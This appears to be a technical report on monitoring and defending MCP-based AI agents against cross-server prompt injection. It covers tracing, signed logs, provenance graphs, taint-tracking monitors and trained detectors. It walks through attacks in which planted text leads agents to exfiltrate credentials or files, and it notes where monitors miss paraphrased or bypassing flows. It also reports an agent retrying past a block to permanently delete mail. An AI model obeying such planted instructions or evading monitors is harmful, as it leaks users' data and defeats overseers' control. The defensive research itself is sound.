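Even on a single server, the session identifier had no settled meaning. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed it, points out that after more than a year, clients still disagreed about what a session was. Some operators used the identifier anyway. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, first ran its MCP server without sessions. This worked well, but the team could not track which clients made which calls, so it began using session identifiers for analytics.

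The July revision removed both the greeting and the header, and each request now stands alone. Operators can't reliably group calls by connection instead, because the specification lets clients mix unrelated requests on one connection, and the log may then merge two conversations.

A server that needs to remember something between calls now issues an explicit handle, such as a shopping basket number, and the model passes it back as an argument. An analyst who can read the arguments can link calls that share a handle. An organisation that keeps only metadata loses a way to link calls, because it could log the old header but doesn't record the arguments that contain the handle.

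The revision also deprecated MCP's logging feature, which lets a server send diagnostic messages to the client. Developers can still use it, and the Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) lists the first revision released on or after July 28, 2027 as the earliest that could remove it. The suggested replacements are a program's ordinary error output, for servers on the user's machine, and OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry and supplies software to collect it.

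This mostly helps security, because OpenTelemetry records have trace IDs and work with tools that many companies already run. But the old feature sent its messages to the client, and so to the organisation using the server, whereas a server's OpenTelemetry records go wherever its operator sends them. If the operator is an outside company, it will usually keep them for itself.

The third change was to standardize the names of the trace fields. Cole (2025) proposed it in *Document OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation Conventions* (SEP-414). Several tools already put trace context in `_meta`, but MCP normally requires a prefix on the names of fields there. One developer might have followed existing practice and written `traceparent`, while another followed the rule and wrote `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`. Neither program would have found the other's identifier, and every trace between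 them would have broken. The specification now exempts `traceparent`, `tracestate` (which holds the data of particular tracing products) and `baggage` from the prefix rule.

### What the default settings leave out

Sending trace context is still optional. A server must reject a request that lacks a protocol version or a list of the client's capabilities, but a request without a trace ID is valid. The specification requires only that the three trace fields follow the W3C formats when a client includes them.

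Whether the trace context fields appear in practice depends partly on the programming language. If the client and server both use the project's Python development kit, the client adds the trace context and the server picks it up automatically. When a request arrives without trace context, the server attaches its span to whatever operation it already had open, so the call looks like part of the server's own work. GitHub's *Support W3C Trace Context Propagation via _meta per SEP-414* records a change to the official Ruby kit, which follows the TypeScript kit in passing the three fields through intact without adding OpenTelemetry, so developers have to supply the tracing themselves. Langfuse's *MCP Tracing*, the documentation of a tracing product, also warns that client and server produce separate traces by default.

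A server can also create spans that nobody keeps. Model Context Protocol's *OpenTelemetry*, the guide to the Python kit, tells developers that their server is "already traced", but explains that nobody collects the spans until someone installs an exporter, the component that sends them to a store. Without an exporter, an organisation could run dozens of servers that create a span for every call and still have no records.

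The field names inside the spans are not final either. OpenTelemetry publishes conventions for these names, and those for MCP date from version 1.39, according to the database company Greptime (2026). OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development", so names can still change. The project has since moved its generative AI conventions, including those for MCP, to a separate repository. In August 2026 TrueFoundry, a vendor of gateway software, described that repository as still in development.

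This causes trouble for anyone who writes detection rules. OpenTelemetry advises existing software not to switch to newer names unless its users ask for them, so both old and new names are in use. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, but the examples in the Kubernetes proposal use the old one. A rule that searches for only one of these names will miss some records. The list in OpenTelemetry's *MCP* also has a field for the MCP session identifier, but clients on the July revision no longer have one.

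Content is not recorded by default, and there are good privacy reasons for this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* marks the messages sent to the model, which include tool calls with their arguments and results, as "Opt-In". The Python kit's spans contain the method, protocol version, request number, tool name and whether the call failed, but no arguments or results. With these settings, a central log of the theft would show `get_posts`, `read_file` and `send_mail` in one trace, but not which file the agent read or who received the email.

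### A lender that put a case number on every call

Guda and colleagues describe a consumer-credit business that had detailed logs but couldn't use them. It used AI agents to check the identities of people applying for credit. The older process, which combined manual work and fixed rules, had handled about 100 cases a day and typically took two to three days per case. In the new process, a coordinating agent directed four others, which used MCP tools to verify documents, fetch credit-bureau data and work out which checks the company's policies required.

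US law requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered. So an auditor would start from the applicant's case number and ask which documents and policy checks had led to the decision. The tool servers had logged their calls without the case number, so the logs were good enough for fixing faults but not for connecting a lookup with a particular applicant. Internal auditors found the problem, which no security test had revealed.

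The company then made the case number a mandatory header on every tool call and logged each response with it. It used the same number to join the coordinating agent's log, the tool-call log and the record of refusals. Auditors could then reconstruct the chain of tool calls for any case from its number alone. They could work forward from an application to the recommendation, or backward from a refusal to the policy documents behind it. Looking up a case also stays fast as the log grows, because an index on the case number locates that case's entries directly.

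The company had to change every tool to accept the number and pass it on, then test and validate each one again. Guda and colleagues conclude that designers must plan for audit before building the tools, because infrastructure can't add it later. They give no figure for the cost, and the audit records are confidential, so their account is the only evidence of how well the system worked.

Their conclusion is probably a little too strong now that MCP has fixed fields for trace context and baggage. A client can put a case number in `baggage` without changing any tool's argument list, and a shared development kit can read it on the server. Somebody still has to update every server, though. The company could require that only because it controlled the tools, and it could not have required the same of a social media platform.

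About one case in five went to a human reviewer and could take up to a week. A case that lasts for days can involve many separate requests, so a trace ID alone would not have joined all its records, and the case number should go in the task field.

### Where to collect the records

An organisation can collect records at four points, and each depends on somebody's cooperation.

| Collection point | What it misses | Who must cooperate |
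| --- | --- | --- |
| Host | What a server did after it received the call; sessions in other hosts | The host's developer, and whoever manages the user's machine |
| Gateway | Calls that go around it, such as those to local servers; the text that prompted a call | The team that runs the network, which has to close the other routes |
| Tool server | Calls to other servers; the reason for a call | The operator of every server, often an outside company |
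| Operating system | What happened on remote servers; which session or instruction led to an action | The owner of the machine |

The gateway is attractive because one installation covers many hosts and puts all their calls into one format. The July revision made its records more dependable. Servers now reject a request if the tool named in the header doesn't match the one in the body, so a client can't show the gateway one tool and call another. Developers can also have a chosen argument copied into a header, which could let a gateway record the recipient of an email without reading the message.

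The specification puts trace context in `_meta`, inside the request body, but the Kubernetes examples send it as an HTTP header. A gateway that reads only headers will miss an identifier in the body. Cole mentions a further proposal to copy values from `_meta` into headers.

The bigger weakness of a gateway is that it doesn't record calls that take another route. In a formal version of their design, Guda and colleagues number each case's entries in sequence, so a lost entry leaves a gap. They prove that an automatic check of the records passes a case if and only if it met all the rules, assuming every tool call goes through the recorder. A script that calls a service directly produces neither an entry nor a gap, so the check may pass a case that broke the rules. They consider this the most important way the design could fail in practice.

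The operating system is the best place to catch such calls. Security software on a laptop can record which programs start, which files they open and which addresses they connect to, whether or not MCP is involved. This covers an agent's terminal commands and requires nothing from the developers of hosts or servers.

Operating system records are hard to interpret. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which hidden instructions in a user's report about a project lead an agent to send out the developer's cloud credentials and delete the project's history. Because the agent runs with the developer's permissions, each step is an ordinary local action. The operating system could tie these actions to the agent's program, but not to the report that caused them. Its records also normally have no trace ID, so an analyst has to match them with tool calls by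 program and time.

Network records are still useful for checking the other collection points. If a laptop connects to a mail service and the host has no record of a `send_mail` call at that time, something has bypassed the host's log. The user may have opened a mail program, but if an agent's own process made the connection, it would be worth investigating.

### Why not just use the host's log?

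An organisation that can collect records from only one place should choose the host, because the host handles every MCP call in a session. Its log of the theft could have contained all three calls, along with the planted post and the user's request, with no need for a trace ID to connect them.

However, a host's log covers only one host. Many employees use a desktop assistant for email and a code editor for programming, and each host writes its own log in its own format. If an attack plants a file through one host and sends it out through the other, neither log contains the whole attack. A central log can join the two logs only if both hosts use the same identifiers for the user and the task.

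The host also records the requests it sends and the responses it receives, which may differ from what the server did. For example, if a mail server confirms a delivery but also sends a second copy to somebody else, the host can log only the confirmation, because the server runs on another company's computers.

The agent, or something it has installed, could also change the log. An agent that can run terminal commands under the user's account may be able to edit a file that the host wrote under the same account. Maxwell's software includes a simple recorder that runs inside the agent's program, but Maxwell recommends it only for well-behaved agents. Malicious code in that program would have access to the program's memory and settings, including the key for signing records, and could use the key to forge records. For anything less trustworthy, Maxwell puts the recorder in a separate process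 between the host and each local server. The host starts the recorder, which then starts the server after removing the signing key from the settings it passes on.

### What signed records prove

A tool server's own records can show what happened after a call arrived, but they depend on the operator's honesty. A malicious operator can omit a second copy of an email that the server sent, invent a result or send no records at all. The server also supplies the name that appears in its responses, and MCP doesn't verify it.

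Cryptography can protect records against later changes. One method is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are the records of the search, the file read and the email, the chain is

*h*₁ = H(*r*₁), *h*₂ = H(*h*₁, *r*₂), *h*₃ = H(*h*₂, *r*₃).

Altering the record of the file read changes *h*₂, and therefore *h*₃. Deleting it leaves the record of the email inconsistent with the hash before it. Someone who tampers with the records could recalculate the later hashes, so the recorder also signs each entry with a private key. Without that key, they can't produce valid signatures for the new hashes.

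Maxwell's recorder signs a receipt for each tool call that lists the tool's name, its arguments, a hash of the result, the time and whether the tool ran. It also arranges the receipts in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. An auditor can then check one of 200 receipts using about eight hashes, without the rest of the log. Maxwell altered each of 200 receipts in turn, and the software detected every change. It also rejected attempts to reorder entries and to reuse receipts from another session. These tests check whether the software applies well-understood mathematics correctly, so a perfect score is unsurprising.

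An intact signature in such a log shows only that the holder of the key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, not that the record was true. Maxwell states that the software offers no defence against a server that reports success but misreports what it did. A call that bypasses the recorder, for example through a terminal, never gets a receipt, and an attacker who controls the core of the operating system can defeat the whole recording scheme.

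The key needs protection too, since anyone who has it can rewrite the whole log and sign the new version. Maxwell advises running the recorder under a separate user account if the key is in a file and the machine also runs untrusted code, because programs under the same account could read the file. Someone could also delete the most recent entries without being detected, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. The usual remedy for both problems is to send the latest hash at short intervals to a system the attacker doesn't control. A rewritten or shortened log then won't match the hash stored there.

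A second record of the same call is more useful than a signature when a server falsifies its records. The recorder beside the host can store a hash of each request and response, and an honest server can store the same hashes. If the two sets differ, at least one record is false. Matching sets show that both records describe the same exchange, but the host's organisation must still rely on the server's own account of anything it did afterwards.

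## Can data be followed from one server to the next?

Joined records can show the order of the three calls in the settings-file theft without showing where the email's body and recipient came from. To deal with this, a monitor can either assume that anything the agent has read may affect anything it does later, or try to trace particular values from one tool call to the next.

### Three conditions in one session

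The first approach needs little more than a label on each tool. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against giving an agent all three capabilities used in the settings-file theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A monitor can apply this warning by flagging any session that sends something out after reading both untrusted text and private data.

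The monitor keeps two yes-or-no marks for each session. The first changes to "yes" when a tool returns text that a stranger could have written, the second when a tool returns private data, and neither changes back. The monitor checks both marks at every outgoing call and flags the call if both are "yes". In the theft, `get_posts` sets the first mark at 09:14:02, `read_file` sets the second at 09:14:06, and `send_mail` triggers the flag three seconds later.

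The rule shouldn't depend on the untrusted text coming first, as it did in the theft. If the agent reads a private file at the start of a session, the contents are normally still in the model's context when a malicious post arrives, so the post can cause a leak without the agent reading the file again.

Rewording the stolen data doesn't help an attacker evade this rule, because the monitor never examines the data. But a lot of ordinary work also meets all three conditions. For example, a customer service agent meets them every time it reads a complaint, looks up the order and replies.

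*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) enforces a stricter version of the rule by blocking calls even when the agent has read no untrusted text. Each session has a classification level that can only rise. An agent can query a confidential database, but the system then blocks any call that would send data outside.

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a gentler version, Argus, which runs in the core of the operating system and so also covers terminal commands. Argus marks any program that reads a sensitive file, any file that program then writes and any program it starts. Once the agent receives a tool's output from a marked program, the agent and all its later commands stay marked for the rest of the session. When a marked program tries to upload data to an approved address, Argus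 doesn't allow the upload automatically but runs a second check that considers which sensitive files the program had touched.

An organisation can also split a job among several agents so that none of them meets all three conditions. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) extends the rule to such teams. Let *C* be the set of agents that can send data out or change something, R(*U*) the agents that untrusted text can reach by passing from one agent to another, and R(*P*) the agents that private data can reach. The team breaks the rule if any agent is in all three sets:

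*C* ∩ R(*U*) ∩ R(*P*) ≠ ∅

The paper's example team breaks the rule because agents pass on the full text of incoming emails. In the corrected version, the agents pass on only a few extracted fields, and no model reads anything else the sender wrote.

### A provenance graph for a leaked credential

The second approach needs a provenance graph, a diagram of which tool results supplied data to which later tool calls. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example to diagram, in which an agent carries out maintenance from a runbook, a written list of steps. The runbook tells the agent to read a "deployment check" value from a local file and put it in a DNS record. Both steps are routine, but the value is the server's API credential, and whoever controls the DNS domain can read the record.

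With invented file names, the graph looks like this:

```
runbook.md --> read_file --> instructions . . . . .

v
check.txt  --> read_file --> "k7Qz93..." ----> dns_update --> DNS record
```

The solid arrows show data moving, and the bottom row shows the leak. An analyst can follow the arrows back from the DNS record to the file. If the file is on a list of private sources and the domain isn't on a list of trusted destinations, the path breaks the policy, even though the agent had permission to use both tools and the value has a harmless-sounding name.

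The dotted line shows a different kind of link. The agent wouldn't have updated the DNS record without the runbook, even though none of the runbook's wording has to appear there. This influence is much harder to record because it happens inside the model.

The same kind of graph distinguishes the conference theft from the harmless request, although both end in a call to `send_mail`. In the harmless session, the recipient's address comes from the user and the body comes from the posts. In the theft, the address comes from a post and the body from the settings file. To draw those arrows, a monitor has to compare the content of tool results with that of later arguments, so it has to run somewhere that handles both, such as the host or a gateway that carries both calls.

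### How AGATE checks a call

AGATE, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, runs at the host and examines tool calls before the host sends them. Its check on data has three steps:

1. When the agent reads a file, a web page or a tool result, AGATE registers it as a source. It stores hashes of 12-character pieces of the text, along with where the text came from.
2. When the model requests a call that would cross a boundary, such as an update to an outside domain, AGATE picks out the arguments that carry data to the destination and looks for pieces with the same hashes.
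3. If it finds a match, it consults the operator's policy on whether data from that source may go to that destination.

AGATE checks authority separately. It looks for an operator rule that allows the tool, or for an approval that a user gave through the host. Each approval covers one exact request and by default expires after 30 minutes or three uses.

Because the checks are separate, permission to update DNS records doesn't include permission to publish a credential in one. The separation also prevents text from granting permission. In one test, a memory file falsely claimed that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. The claim had no effect because AGATE accepts approvals only from the host's approval system. No tools had been allowed in advance, so AGATE denied the refund call.

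AGATE should catch the DNS leak if it has registered the file and the operator hasn't declared the domain trusted. But Zhang and colleagues only walk through how the design would handle the leak, and didn't test whether AGATE blocks it. They ran the attack without AGATE, using a dummy value on two hosts, and both times the agent put the value in the DNS request.

The paper's test collection of 153 attack-chain records consists of 76 from incidents and earlier studies, 49 that test different ways of presenting an attack, and 28 that fill gaps in coverage. A record requires only that an agent either carried out the attack or refused, so the total is not a count of attacks stopped. In one result relevant to cross-server attacks, agents refused 52% of runs in which the text made the attack apparent, but only 17% of runs in which it looked like routine work. The two sets of runs used different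 scenarios, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

Twelve scenarios with business tools come closest to a detection result. On a host where AGATE could only record its findings, the call that the attacker wanted occurred in all twelve. On a host where AGATE could block calls, it occurred in two, and in one of those the agent was doing the legitimate task. However, only the first host received an instruction that carried the scenario's content into the agent's context, so the difference can't be attributed to AGATE.

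The replay tests are more convincing, but they support a narrower claim. Zhang and colleagues made 252 runs of 63 scenarios, then rebuilt each graph from the stored events and compared it with the one AGATE had built live. The graphs matched for all 63 scenarios on both hosts. An investigator can therefore recover the same graph weeks later, but it will lack anything that AGATE never recorded. In an earlier audit, one tool's effect came about 25 seconds after the call finished and left no event.

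AGATE also interfered with harmless work. It denied eight calls across six of the eleven file-processing scenarios. Five denials blocked legitimate reuse of content, two came from false matches on file names, and one correctly applied the policy. The team didn't measure how many tasks failed as a result. Still, file-processing agents mostly copy text from one file into another, and content matching doesn't show whether the user wanted the copy.

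### Learned flows and written rules

AGATE needs a person to write its policy on which flows are acceptable. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) tries to learn such a policy from earlier runs instead. For every argument of every call, it records whether the value came from the user, a trusted tool or an untrusted one, and whether the agent copied, derived or generated it. It then looks for patterns that occurred only in harmless runs or only in attacks.

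The system allows a call that fits only harmless patterns and blocks one that fits only attack patterns. If the evidence is mixed, it checks sensitive values, such as account numbers, against a list from earlier harmless runs. A language model decides the remaining cases by comparing the call with the user's request. Sequeira and Iqbal built one version around a trained classifier and another around combinations of eleven hand-written tests. The second version allows a call that matches no learned pattern, so it is less strict than the term "permitted flows" suggests.

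The agent itself reports where each value came from, and an agent under an attacker's influence might report this incorrectly. Agent-Sentry checks some of these claims against the text of the supposed source. Sequeira and Iqbal say this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) returned to rules written by people, but expressed them in a formal logic that existing software can check against any log. They applied the rules to recorded runs from three benchmarks. AgentDojo tests prompt injection against simulated banking, travel, Slack and office agents. STAC contains 483 attack chains in which ordinary-looking calls lead up to a harmful last step. R-Judge contains 571 records of agents at work, 301 of them labelled unsafe.

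Their five general rules all require an earlier approval for some type of risky action, such as a deletion, a payment or an export. In symbols:

□ ∀*a* (risky(*a*) → ◆ approved(*a*))

Here □ means "at every point in the log" and ◆ means "at some earlier point". The rule is sensible, but AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, because the user sends one message and the agent does the rest alone. Every risky action therefore breaks the rule, and a list of risky tool names would have worked equally well. In banking, where the agent's job is to make payments, the general rules fired on 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

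This is a fault of the attack benchmarks more than of agents. Kekatos and colleagues found that in 52.5% of runs in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service conversations, the user had given permission before the agent changed anything. They propose twelve fields for future logs, including an approval identifier, the source of the data, and the state of the affected system before and after each action.

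A rule about where data came from can do better. Take two banking sessions with the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, send money. In the first, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions. In the second, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an email. The rule that separates them is

□ ∀*p* (transfer(*p*) → ◆ known(*p*)),

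where *p* is the payee, and "known" means that *p* has already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. Compared with the general payment rule, this cut the number of flagged harmless banking runs from 11 to 6 out of 25, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%.

The rule is only as reliable as the history it uses. A single line of planted text could make an attacker's account look familiar, and it defeated the rule's first version in 94% of the banking runs that version had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then counted a payee as known only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. After this change, the same planted text never worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. The two versions give identical results when there is no attacker, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the first version's weakness.

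| Method | Tested on | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-Sentry rules, tested on the runs used to fit them | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 94.3% | 4.9% |
| Agent-Sentry rules, tested on held-out runs | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 93.2% | 12.9% |
| Agent-Sentry rules, fitted on a separate, larger set | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 95.0% | 20.9% |
| Kekatos and colleagues, five general rules | AgentDojo | 70.1% | 29.3% |
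| Kekatos and colleagues, five general rules | STAC | 71.8% | No harmless runs in the set |
| Kekatos and colleagues, five general rules | R-Judge | 23.6% of unsafe records | 16.3% |
| Kekatos and colleagues, known payee | AgentDojo banking | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Kekatos and colleagues, known email recipient | AgentDojo office work | 39.2% | 10.9% |

AgentDyn is a newer benchmark with GitHub, shopping and daily-life agents. The first row gives Agent-Sentry's headline figures, but the next two better indicate how it would perform on new work. Most of the change is in false alarms, because new harmless tasks produce patterns that are new to the system. Agent-Sentry's lead over the written rules is probably real, but it had examples of the benchmark's attacks to learn from and a language model for the hard cases, which Kekatos and colleagues did not. Their general rules caught least on R-Judge,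 where most of the unsafe records are harmful because of what the agent wrote, such as dangerous advice, rather than which tools it called.

### What a graph catches that a flat check misses

A simpler alternative to a graph is a flat check, which tests only whether the values in a call appear somewhere in the session's earlier results. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, compared the two on three scenarios. The graph version gives each piece of data one of five trust levels, from tool descriptions at the bottom to the operator's instructions at the top. A call *c* then gets the lowest level of anything that fed into it, however many steps back:

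MinTrust(*c*) = min { trust(*d*) : *d* is an ancestor of *c* }

In one scenario, an untrusted email asks for a wire transfer, a formatting tool tidies the text, and the agent sends the result to the finance department. The flat check finds the text in the formatting tool's output and allows the call, while the graph traces it one step further back, to the email. In another scenario, a contact record combines a trusted name with an email address that an outsider supplied. The flat check treats the record as a single item, while the graph stores a separate trust level for each field.

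In the scenario that gives the paper its title, the agent tries to read a protected file, the monitor refuses, and the agent then emails somebody to say that the file exists. No data has flowed from the file, but the refusal itself gave the agent information. Chinaei's system records the refusal in the graph, links it to the next tool call, and blocks that call.

The graph version stopped all three attacks and the flat check stopped none. This demonstrates the mechanism but is little evidence of performance, because Chinaei built each scenario to isolate one difference and kept the flat check deliberately simple. Nobody measured false alarms, which could be severe. If an agent hit a permission error and moved on to something unrelated, its next call would be blocked. The published procedure seems to treat that block as a new refusal, which would block the following call too. The default trust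 threshold would also stop the harmless conference request if the operator had labelled social media posts as untrusted, because the summary in the email comes from those posts.

### When the model rewrites the data

Security tools have long been able to follow a value as ordinary software copies it from one place in memory to another. A language model, however, produces new text from the text it reads, with no record of which input words led to which output words. It can summarise a medical record in an email that discloses the diagnosis without repeating any phrase from the record. A monitor that matches text finds no link between the record and the email.

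Zhang and colleagues saw a related failure in a test where an agent cleaned up a simulated mailbox. AGATE denied a call because its content matched a registered source. The agent changed the parameters and tried again, and its request to permanently delete mail went through.

One response is to compare meanings. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes a system called NeuroTaint that first looks for shared text, then uses a small language model to judge whether an outgoing argument means much the same as something the agent read earlier. If neither test finds a link, NeuroTaint looks for influence, which the DNS graph shows as a dotted line. It replaces the suspicious source with neutral text and has a language model judge whether the agent would still have made the call.

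NeuroTaint was tested on 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. Its reported precision and recall imply that it found about 187 of the 200 real flows and made about 16 false reports. Its F1 score, which combines the two kinds of error and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES, an earlier system that relies on labels and known paths between tools. Cai and colleagues built both NeuroTaint and the benchmark, so another team's test might show a smaller gap. NeuroTaint also needs the full content of the session, including the model's reasoning, and it analyses the session afterwards, when any stolen data has already gone.

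The other approach is to assume that the agent's output contains data from its sources, instead of looking for similarities. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), anything the agent writes keeps the labels of the records it came from. A summary of two people's records can go out only with authorisation for both, however the model phrases it. But labels accumulate. After an agent has read enough, almost everything it writes carries some restriction, and the system begins to behave like the three-condition rule with more detailed labels.

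### Why not simply forbid the flow?

If these flows are so dangerous and hard to follow, it seems better to prevent them by giving agents narrow permissions. Willison takes roughly this view. Vendors say their products catch 95% of attacks, but he considers that a failing grade in security and advises users to avoid the three-way combination altogether.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) makes this a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, or it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person's approval. For an email assistant, Meta suggests accepting mail only from trusted senders, removing access to private data, or sending only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.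 *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) automates a similar choice. In its example company, an agent that can read the database loses permission to send external email.

This kind of prevention works however persuasive the planted text is, provided the agent really has no way to send data out. A detector, by contrast, has to catch each new attack.

But each of Meta's options takes away something the user wanted from an email assistant, and measurements suggest the loss can be large. Sequeira and Iqbal tested CaMeL, which confines the agent to steps derived from the user's request. It blocked 99.3% of attacks but let only 31.0% of harmless runs finish unhindered, and it took 26.6 seconds per run, compared with four to six for their own system, Agent-Sentry. Progent, which applies written permissions to each tool, allowed 93.7% of harmless runs and blocked 88.4% of attacks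 on the AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks. On Sequeira and Iqbal's own larger benchmark, it blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of harmless runs. These figures come from the developers of a competing system, though the full block on data between servers that Maloyan and Namiot tested also reduced usefulness.

The same permission can be right in one session and wrong in the next. In one of the office tasks, the user wants to email a contact named Lily. In another, the user asks the agent to delete a calendar event, but planted text tells it to email Lily. A list of permitted recipients must either include Lily and let the attack through or leave her out and break the legitimate task. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) adds that even a cooperative agent with valid permissions may carry a sensitive value from one tool to another while doing its job.

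If an agent has one narrow job, removing the abilities it doesn't need is easier and safer than monitoring how it uses them. An agent that sorts incoming invoices, for example, has no need to email strangers. This argument is weaker for general assistants, because people connect them to several servers to move information between those servers.

Prevention and detection can also use the same records. Meta allows an agent to change its combination of properties partway through a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing its ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. To enforce that, the host has to track what the session has already read, which is the same information a three-condition monitor needs. AGATE applies the same checks on both of its test hosts, and only the host determines whether a finding blocks the call or is logged.

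Blocking only works if the records arrive in time. In the AgentDojo runs, the general rules of Kekatos and colleagues fired before the harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks and at the call itself in another 17.7%. A host that checked the rules during the run could have intervened in all of these attacks, but someone reading a central log the next morning would have been too late. However, a host that blocked every flagged call would also have interrupted 29.3% of the harmless runs. It makes more sense to block the few flows that are almost never legitimate, such as a credential going to an unknown domain, and to log the rest or ask the user about them.

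The same records could make those approval requests more useful. Meta warns that people may confirm a warning without reading it, and the WhatsApp dialog in the Invariant Labs demonstration gave the user little reason to refuse. With a provenance graph, the host could have shown the victim of the conference theft that the recipient's address came from a stranger's post and the email's body came from a settings file.

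## Can software learn to recognise an attacked session?

An organisation can train a program to recognise attacked sessions instead of writing policies and rules by hand. The program learns from recorded sessions labelled as harmless or attacked, much as spam filters learn from labelled email. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) applies this method to MCP tool calls, using eight kinds of model. The best models scored very well, probably partly because the attacks in the test closely resembled those in the training data.

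### Turning a session into a graph

Zavrak represents each session as a graph, with one point for every tool call and two kinds of link. An order link joins each call to the next. A data link joins two calls if the later one seems to reuse something the earlier one returned.

Zavrak's own example is a session in which an agent reads sensitive data from a file and then emails it out. With invented values, it might look like this:

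| Call | Tool | Arguments | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `read_file` | `token.txt` | `tq48Lm20xv91` |
| 2 | `send_mail` | An outside address; body `tq48Lm20xv91` | `Delivered` |

The graph has two points, joined by an order link. To check for a data link, the software searches the arguments of the second call for the first 50 characters of the first result. It also searches for each of the result's first five words, ignoring any with four characters or fewer. The token appears in the body of the email, so the two points get a data link as well.

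The graph would have the same shape if an agent read the door code of a meeting room and emailed it to a visitor. Each point therefore also carries a description of its call, and Zavrak tried two kinds. The metadata version contains the tool's name, the length of the result and a number computed from the arguments that doesn't reveal what they were. The content version contains one embedding for the call's arguments and one for its result. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from text so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.

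Some of the software's shortcuts would matter in the conference theft. It doesn't look for data links from results longer than 1,000 characters, so the 2 KB settings file would have no data link to the email that sent it out. It also embeds only the first 512 characters of each text. If the attacker's post were the last of the twenty, the embedding would leave out the planted instructions. The graph also has no field for the server, so the detector gets no information about when a session moves from one server to another.

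### Measuring a detector with AUROC

A trained detector gives each session a score, and a higher score means the session is more suspicious. Zavrak's main measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

Suppose three attacked sessions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless sessions score 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair an attacked session with a harmless one. The attacked session scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

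Most of the experiments use RAS-Eval (Fu, Yuan and Wang, 2025), a benchmark built from tasks such as checking a calendar or searching the web. Zavrak took 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions from it, covering 80 tasks. A program that flagged every session would classify about 86% of these sessions correctly, because that is the share that were attacked, but its AUROC would be only 0.5. AUROC is therefore a better measure than accuracy for such lopsided data.

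### How random splits inflate the score

Researchers test a detector on sessions that they held back during training, and they often choose those sessions at random. With some 4,400 sessions and only 80 tasks, a random choice puts nearly every task in both the training set and the test set. Zavrak compared this with a stricter method that divides the tasks themselves: 70% for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training and 20% for the test. The same graph-based model got very different scores:

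| Information used | AUROC, random split | AUROC, split by task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

A detector that uses metadata is not much better than guessing on unfamiliar tasks, although its results with a random split look good enough to be useful. The score of 0.640 on unfamiliar tasks is also rough, with a standard deviation of 0.106 over three runs.

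Although every task has harmless sessions, recognising the task helps a detector, probably because the proportion of attacked sessions varies between tasks. Fu and colleagues wrote one direct and one indirect attack for each tool, then combined them in every possible way within a task. A task that uses *n* tools can have up to 2²ⁿ − 1 attacked versions, which is 3 for one tool, 15 for two and 255 for four. The harmless sessions come from eight models working through the same 80 tasks, so they are spread far more evenly across tasks. A detector that recognised a task with many tools from the tool names could guess "attacked" and usually be right.

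Zavrak concludes that a detector needs content, which would also make the log much more sensitive. The conclusion is convincing for RAS-Eval, where the benchmark's software overwrites the arguments or results of calls that the agent would have made anyway. About 82% of the attacks change both. The sequence of tools can stay the same, so metadata reveals little. But in the conference theft, the planted text led to a file read and an email that the user never asked for, and both would appear in the metadata. Metadata may therefore be more useful against cross-server attacks than one would expect from the 0.64 result, although Zavrak's results do not test this.

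### The best detectors ignored the links

Three of Zavrak's models were graph neural networks, which adjust the description of each call using the calls linked to it. The best reached an AUROC of 0.917 using content. An ordinary neural network that ignored the links reached 0.896, so the graph added little.

Models that combine many decision trees did better than either. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. For each session, Zavrak gave these models only the average and maximum of each number in the embeddings across all the calls. XGBoost reached 0.975 and a random forest reached 0.974. Even logistic regression, one of the simplest methods in statistics, matched the best graph network.

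An organisation can run such models cheaply, but the result is less encouraging as evidence for joint monitoring. Averages and maximums don't depend on order, so XGBoost would give a session the same score if its calls had happened in reverse. It could detect that a session contained both a private file and a message to a stranger, but not that the message came after the file. Zavrak also didn't test a detector that judges each call separately. If a single odd argument or result is enough to detect most of these attacks, a monitor on one server could have caught them too.

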